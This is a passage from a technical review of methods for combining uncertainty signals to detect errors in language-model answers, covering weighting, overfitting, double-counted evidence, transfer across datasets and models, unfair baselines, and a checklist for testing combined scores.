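| All scores | 18 of 20 | 0.034 |

All six token-probability scores, which include the average probability, the lowest probability and the entropy, summarise the same list of numbers, so a weighted combination of them adds little to the best one. It's harder to judge how much the other scores add to the text-only ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score had an AUROC of 0.828, but the best score in the full set, which includes the text-only ones, had 0.818. This suggests that the analyses didn't use exactly the same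 answers.

More flexible methods can sometimes combine signals better than a weighted sum. On OpenR1-Math, the weighted average levelled off at 0.80 to 0.86, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.90 for both Gemini models. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can use one signal only in the cases where another is uninformative. But flexible methods also overfit more easily. Chauhan and colleagues found that on long texts, gradient boosting, which builds its trees one after another, sometimes got worse with more data.

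Combining a probe with semantic entropy gave mixed results. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict correctness from the hidden state just before the answer begins. They then used logistic regression to combine the probe's score with semantic entropy from ten samples, and tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets. The two signals correlated at 0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA, low enough that combining them could help. But the joint score had a higher AUROC than the better single signal in only 5 of 12 cases, three of them with Qwen3 4B.

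The worst case was Ministral 8B on a medical set, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the joint score 0.628. A fitted combination shouldn't score this far below semantic entropy alone, because it could give the probe no weight. The likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination to the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can score almost perfectly on the questions it was trained on, so the regression gives it far too much weight.

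The formula shows how much this can lower the AUROC. Suppose the probe has a separation of 3 on its training questions but only 0.25 on new ones, while semantic entropy has 1.05 on both. If the signals are uncorrelated, the weights fitted to the training questions give an AUROC of 0.66 on new questions, while the right weights would give 0.78. Phillips and colleagues call the bias mild and limit it with a penalty on large weights, but it may not have been mild in this case. With only 150 test questions per case, most of the other differences are too small to interpret individually.

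### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Combination | What it had to beat | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del and colleagues | Verbal confidence and consistency from two runs, fixed weights | The better of the two | 17 of 17 tasks |
| Pandey and colleagues | Hedging ratio and verbal confidence, fixed weights | The better of the two | 13 of 21 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Various pairs, fixed weights | The best method in the panel | 19 of 64 and 10 of 36 |
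| Chauhan and colleagues | Many scores of several kinds, learned weights | The best single score | 30 of 32 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Six token-probability scores, learned weights | The best of the six | 11 of 20 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Probe and semantic entropy, learned weights | The better of the two | 5 of 12 |

Some of the results disagree only because they use different baselines. Del and colleagues average their results over three models, which can hide losses on individual models, although in mathematics the combined score won for every model on every task. The benchmark of computer-use agents uses a much stricter comparison than the other studies.

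The remaining differences mostly fit the formula. Combinations did best when the signals came from different processes, such as the confidence a model reports and the answers it gives when asked again, and when neither signal was much weaker than the other. Combining scores computed from the same token probabilities gained almost nothing. Wang and Zhang found that hybrid methods did well in most settings of their benchmark, though no method was best in every setting. Learned weights can handle a weak signal better than fixed weights, but only if its weakness is apparent in the data used to fit them.

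### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two signals each put the chance of a right answer at 90%. A common shortcut treats them as independent and multiplies their odds, 9 to 1 each, to get 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If one signal is just a copy of the other, the correct figure is still 90%. A user relying on the combined score would then expect one error in 82 answers, when the actual rate is one in ten.

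Multiplying the odds can go wrong even when the signals are independent within each class. If 80% of all answers are right, each signal's 90% already includes that base rate, so multiplying the odds counts it twice. Dividing the product by the base-rate odds of 4 to 1 corrects this and gives about 20 to 1, or 95%.

When all the evidence is duplicated, a calibration check can detect this kind of error but AUROC can't, because multiplying copies together doesn't change the order of the answers. Duplicates also worsen the ranking when they are combined with a different signal. If consistency and verbal confidence each have a separation of 0.8 and are uncorrelated within each class, their average has an AUROC of 0.79. Averaging four near-identical consistency scores with one verbal report lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the report gets only a fifth of the weight.

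### Errors that no signal separates

Adding signals can't help with wrong answers that look just like right ones on every signal, such as a misconception that the model repeats in every sample and reports with high confidence. If a share *m* of the wrong answers is like this, then no combination can have an AUROC above

$$1 - \frac{m}{2}$$

For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right and 400 are wrong, and 160 of the wrong ones are indistinguishable from right ones. The highest possible AUROC is 0.80. Even if a combined score removed the other 240 errors, 160 of the remaining 760 answers (21%) would be wrong. A stricter threshold wouldn't reduce that rate, because it would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

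Phillips and colleagues observed a floor of this kind for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores alone, they couldn't get the error rate among accepted answers down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the floor because it distinguished some errors from right answers with the same entropy.

The joint score ranked the answers worse overall than semantic entropy did, but it was better among the answers that the system would accept, which matter most for this use. Judged by AUROC alone, it would have looked worse (0.791 against 0.811). But it reduced a measure of the excess errors accepted over all possible thresholds from 0.132 to 0.114.

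### Weights that do not transfer

Weights carry over well between similar datasets. Chauhan and colleagues trained their combinations on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The combinations still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and did worse in three. Their AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of combinations trained on the target dataset. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test transfer to a different model or a different kind of task, where we should expect the weights to carry over less well.

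A signal can even reverse direction from one dataset to another. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) measured how well several signals predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B had solved a mathematics problem. Low mean token entropy predicted a right answer on GSM8K (AUROC 0.691) but a wrong one on the harder MATH500 (AUROC 0.390). The log-probability of the whole solution predicted correctness on both datasets (AUROC 0.719 and 0.862).

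If these two signals are uncorrelated within each class, the best weights for GSM8K raise the AUROC on that dataset from 0.72 to 0.78, but the same weights lower the AUROC on MATH500 from 0.86 to 0.74. Testing the combination only on GSM8K would not have revealed this drop.

The reversal may be related to length. On MATH500, length alone predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.85, and a long failed solution can contain many routine tokens that lower its average entropy. Whatever the cause, a combination needs to be tested on each new kind of problem.

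A joint score can transfer less well to a new model than to a new dataset. Kumar and colleagues ranked the uncertainty methods by AUROC for each pairing of model and dataset, then correlated the rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.79 between datasets for the same open model and 0.69 between different open models on the same dataset. Between an open model and the commercial ones, it was only 0.08, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.37. If we can't tell from one model which signals work best on another, we have little reason to expect weights learned on the first to be right for the second.

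Shifts in scale are easier to fix. A sum of standardised signals depends on each signal's mean and spread, which differ between models but can be estimated without marked answers. When Pandey and colleagues estimated them from 90 unmarked answers per model instead of the full test data, their measure of accuracy across all possible thresholds fell only from 0.899 to 0.894.

### When the target is not correctness

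A combined score, like a trained head, is fitted to one outcome and may predict others poorly. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicted abstention better than token probability did, while token probability was better at predicting correctness. If we take the AUROCs from that case and assume a within-class correlation of 0.3, the best weights for predicting abstention give verbal confidence about 14 times the weight of token probability. The resulting score predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.66 for token probability alone. A developer who fitted a combined score to the model's own abstentions, perhaps because they don't need to be graded, would get a score that predicts abstention well but detects errors poorly.

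Similar-sounding targets can also favour different signals. Kumar and colleagues measured both whether a click missed and by how far. Distance can matter because a near miss may be harmless, while a click on an unrelated button may cause problems. For the open models, the method that best detected misses also best ranked them by distance in only 2 of 16 cases.

### Unfair baselines

Even a sound combination can look better than it is if the scores it is compared with get less data, fewer samples or no training. Chauhan and colleagues found that the best combination had the lowest calibration error in 29 of 32 settings. But they had used labeled answers to train the combinations on how often each score went with a correct answer, and had not done this for most of the single scores. Training a logistic regression on a single score would give it the same advantage and might remove much of the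 difference.

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) illustrate several of these problems in *BEACON*. They trained a gradient-boosted classifier on 31 features of answers from Mistral 7B, pooled from seven question sets. It detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the best single-signal baseline, a form of semantic entropy. The paper's headline gain of 0.23 comes from the best single run; the average gain over five runs was 0.22. The classifier was trained on labeled answers, whereas the baselines were raw, untrained scores.

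One baseline, another entropy over groups of similar answers, had an AUROC of 0.28, but reversing the signal gives 0.72. The best single signal would then score 0.72 instead of the 0.60 used in the comparison, and the gain from combining would shrink to 0.09. The classifier could learn the reversed direction from its training data, and this feature ranked as the most important of all 31.

Bera and colleagues don't explain why this entropy was lower for wrong answers. It could be a coding error, or the model might really be more consistent when it is wrong. Mixing datasets could also produce it, if they computed this baseline before standardising each dataset. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. If the samples agreed more on the datasets with many errors, entropy would be lower for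 wrong answers overall, even if it worked normally within each dataset. Reversing the signal would raise its AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72 on this pooled data, but we can't assume that the reversed signal would be useful on a single dataset. Computing the AUROC within each dataset would show whether it is.

The same mixture casts doubt on the 0.81. Given the sizes and error rates that the paper lists for the seven datasets, a score based only on which dataset each example came from would have an AUROC of about 0.78. The classifier didn't receive the dataset's name, but the features may have revealed it. Bera and colleagues standardised each feature separately within each dataset, which removes differences in the average but can leave values that identify the dataset. For example, an entropy of exactly zero becomes a different number in each dataset, and a decision tree can learn to recognise those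 numbers.

Within single datasets, classifiers of the same kind had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.75. They had less training data, which may account for part of the drop. The labels are also a concern, because an answer counted as right only if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer. The classifier may have learned which answers fail that test rather than which are false.

### How to test a combined score

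1. **Fix the target, the answers and the budget.** If the combined score uses two samples, the single signals should get two as well.
2. **Group the signals by their evidence.** Start with the best score from each group.
3. **Predict the gain.** Estimate each signal's separation and the within-class correlation, then apply the formula. An observed gain far above the prediction may come from coarse signals or from a leak, such as a classifier that recognises the dataset. A gain far below it suggests badly fitted weights.
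4. **Separate the stages of training.** Fit probes and heads on some questions, the weights on others, and test on a third set. If marked answers are scarce, fit the weights to probe scores for questions that the probe didn't see in training, using cross-validation.
5. **Treat the single signals equally.** Fit a one-signal regression to each, which also corrects reversed signs and calibration. Choose the best single signal, and the best method of combining, before looking at the test answers.
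6. **Include an equal-weight average.** If learned weights don't beat it, the simpler score is safer to move to new data.
7. **Test the difference directly.** Resample whole questions and recompute both AUROCs each time. With 150 answers, half of them right, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than most of the gains in the studies above. With 1,000 answers it is about 0.015.
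8. **Look within each dataset and at the accepted answers.** Report results for each dataset separately, and give the error rate among the most confident answers at the share the system would accept.
9. **Freeze the weights and change the setting.** Test the same weights on another dataset and another model, next to the best single signal. If the combined score loses its lead there, mark a hundred or so new answers and refit it before using it.
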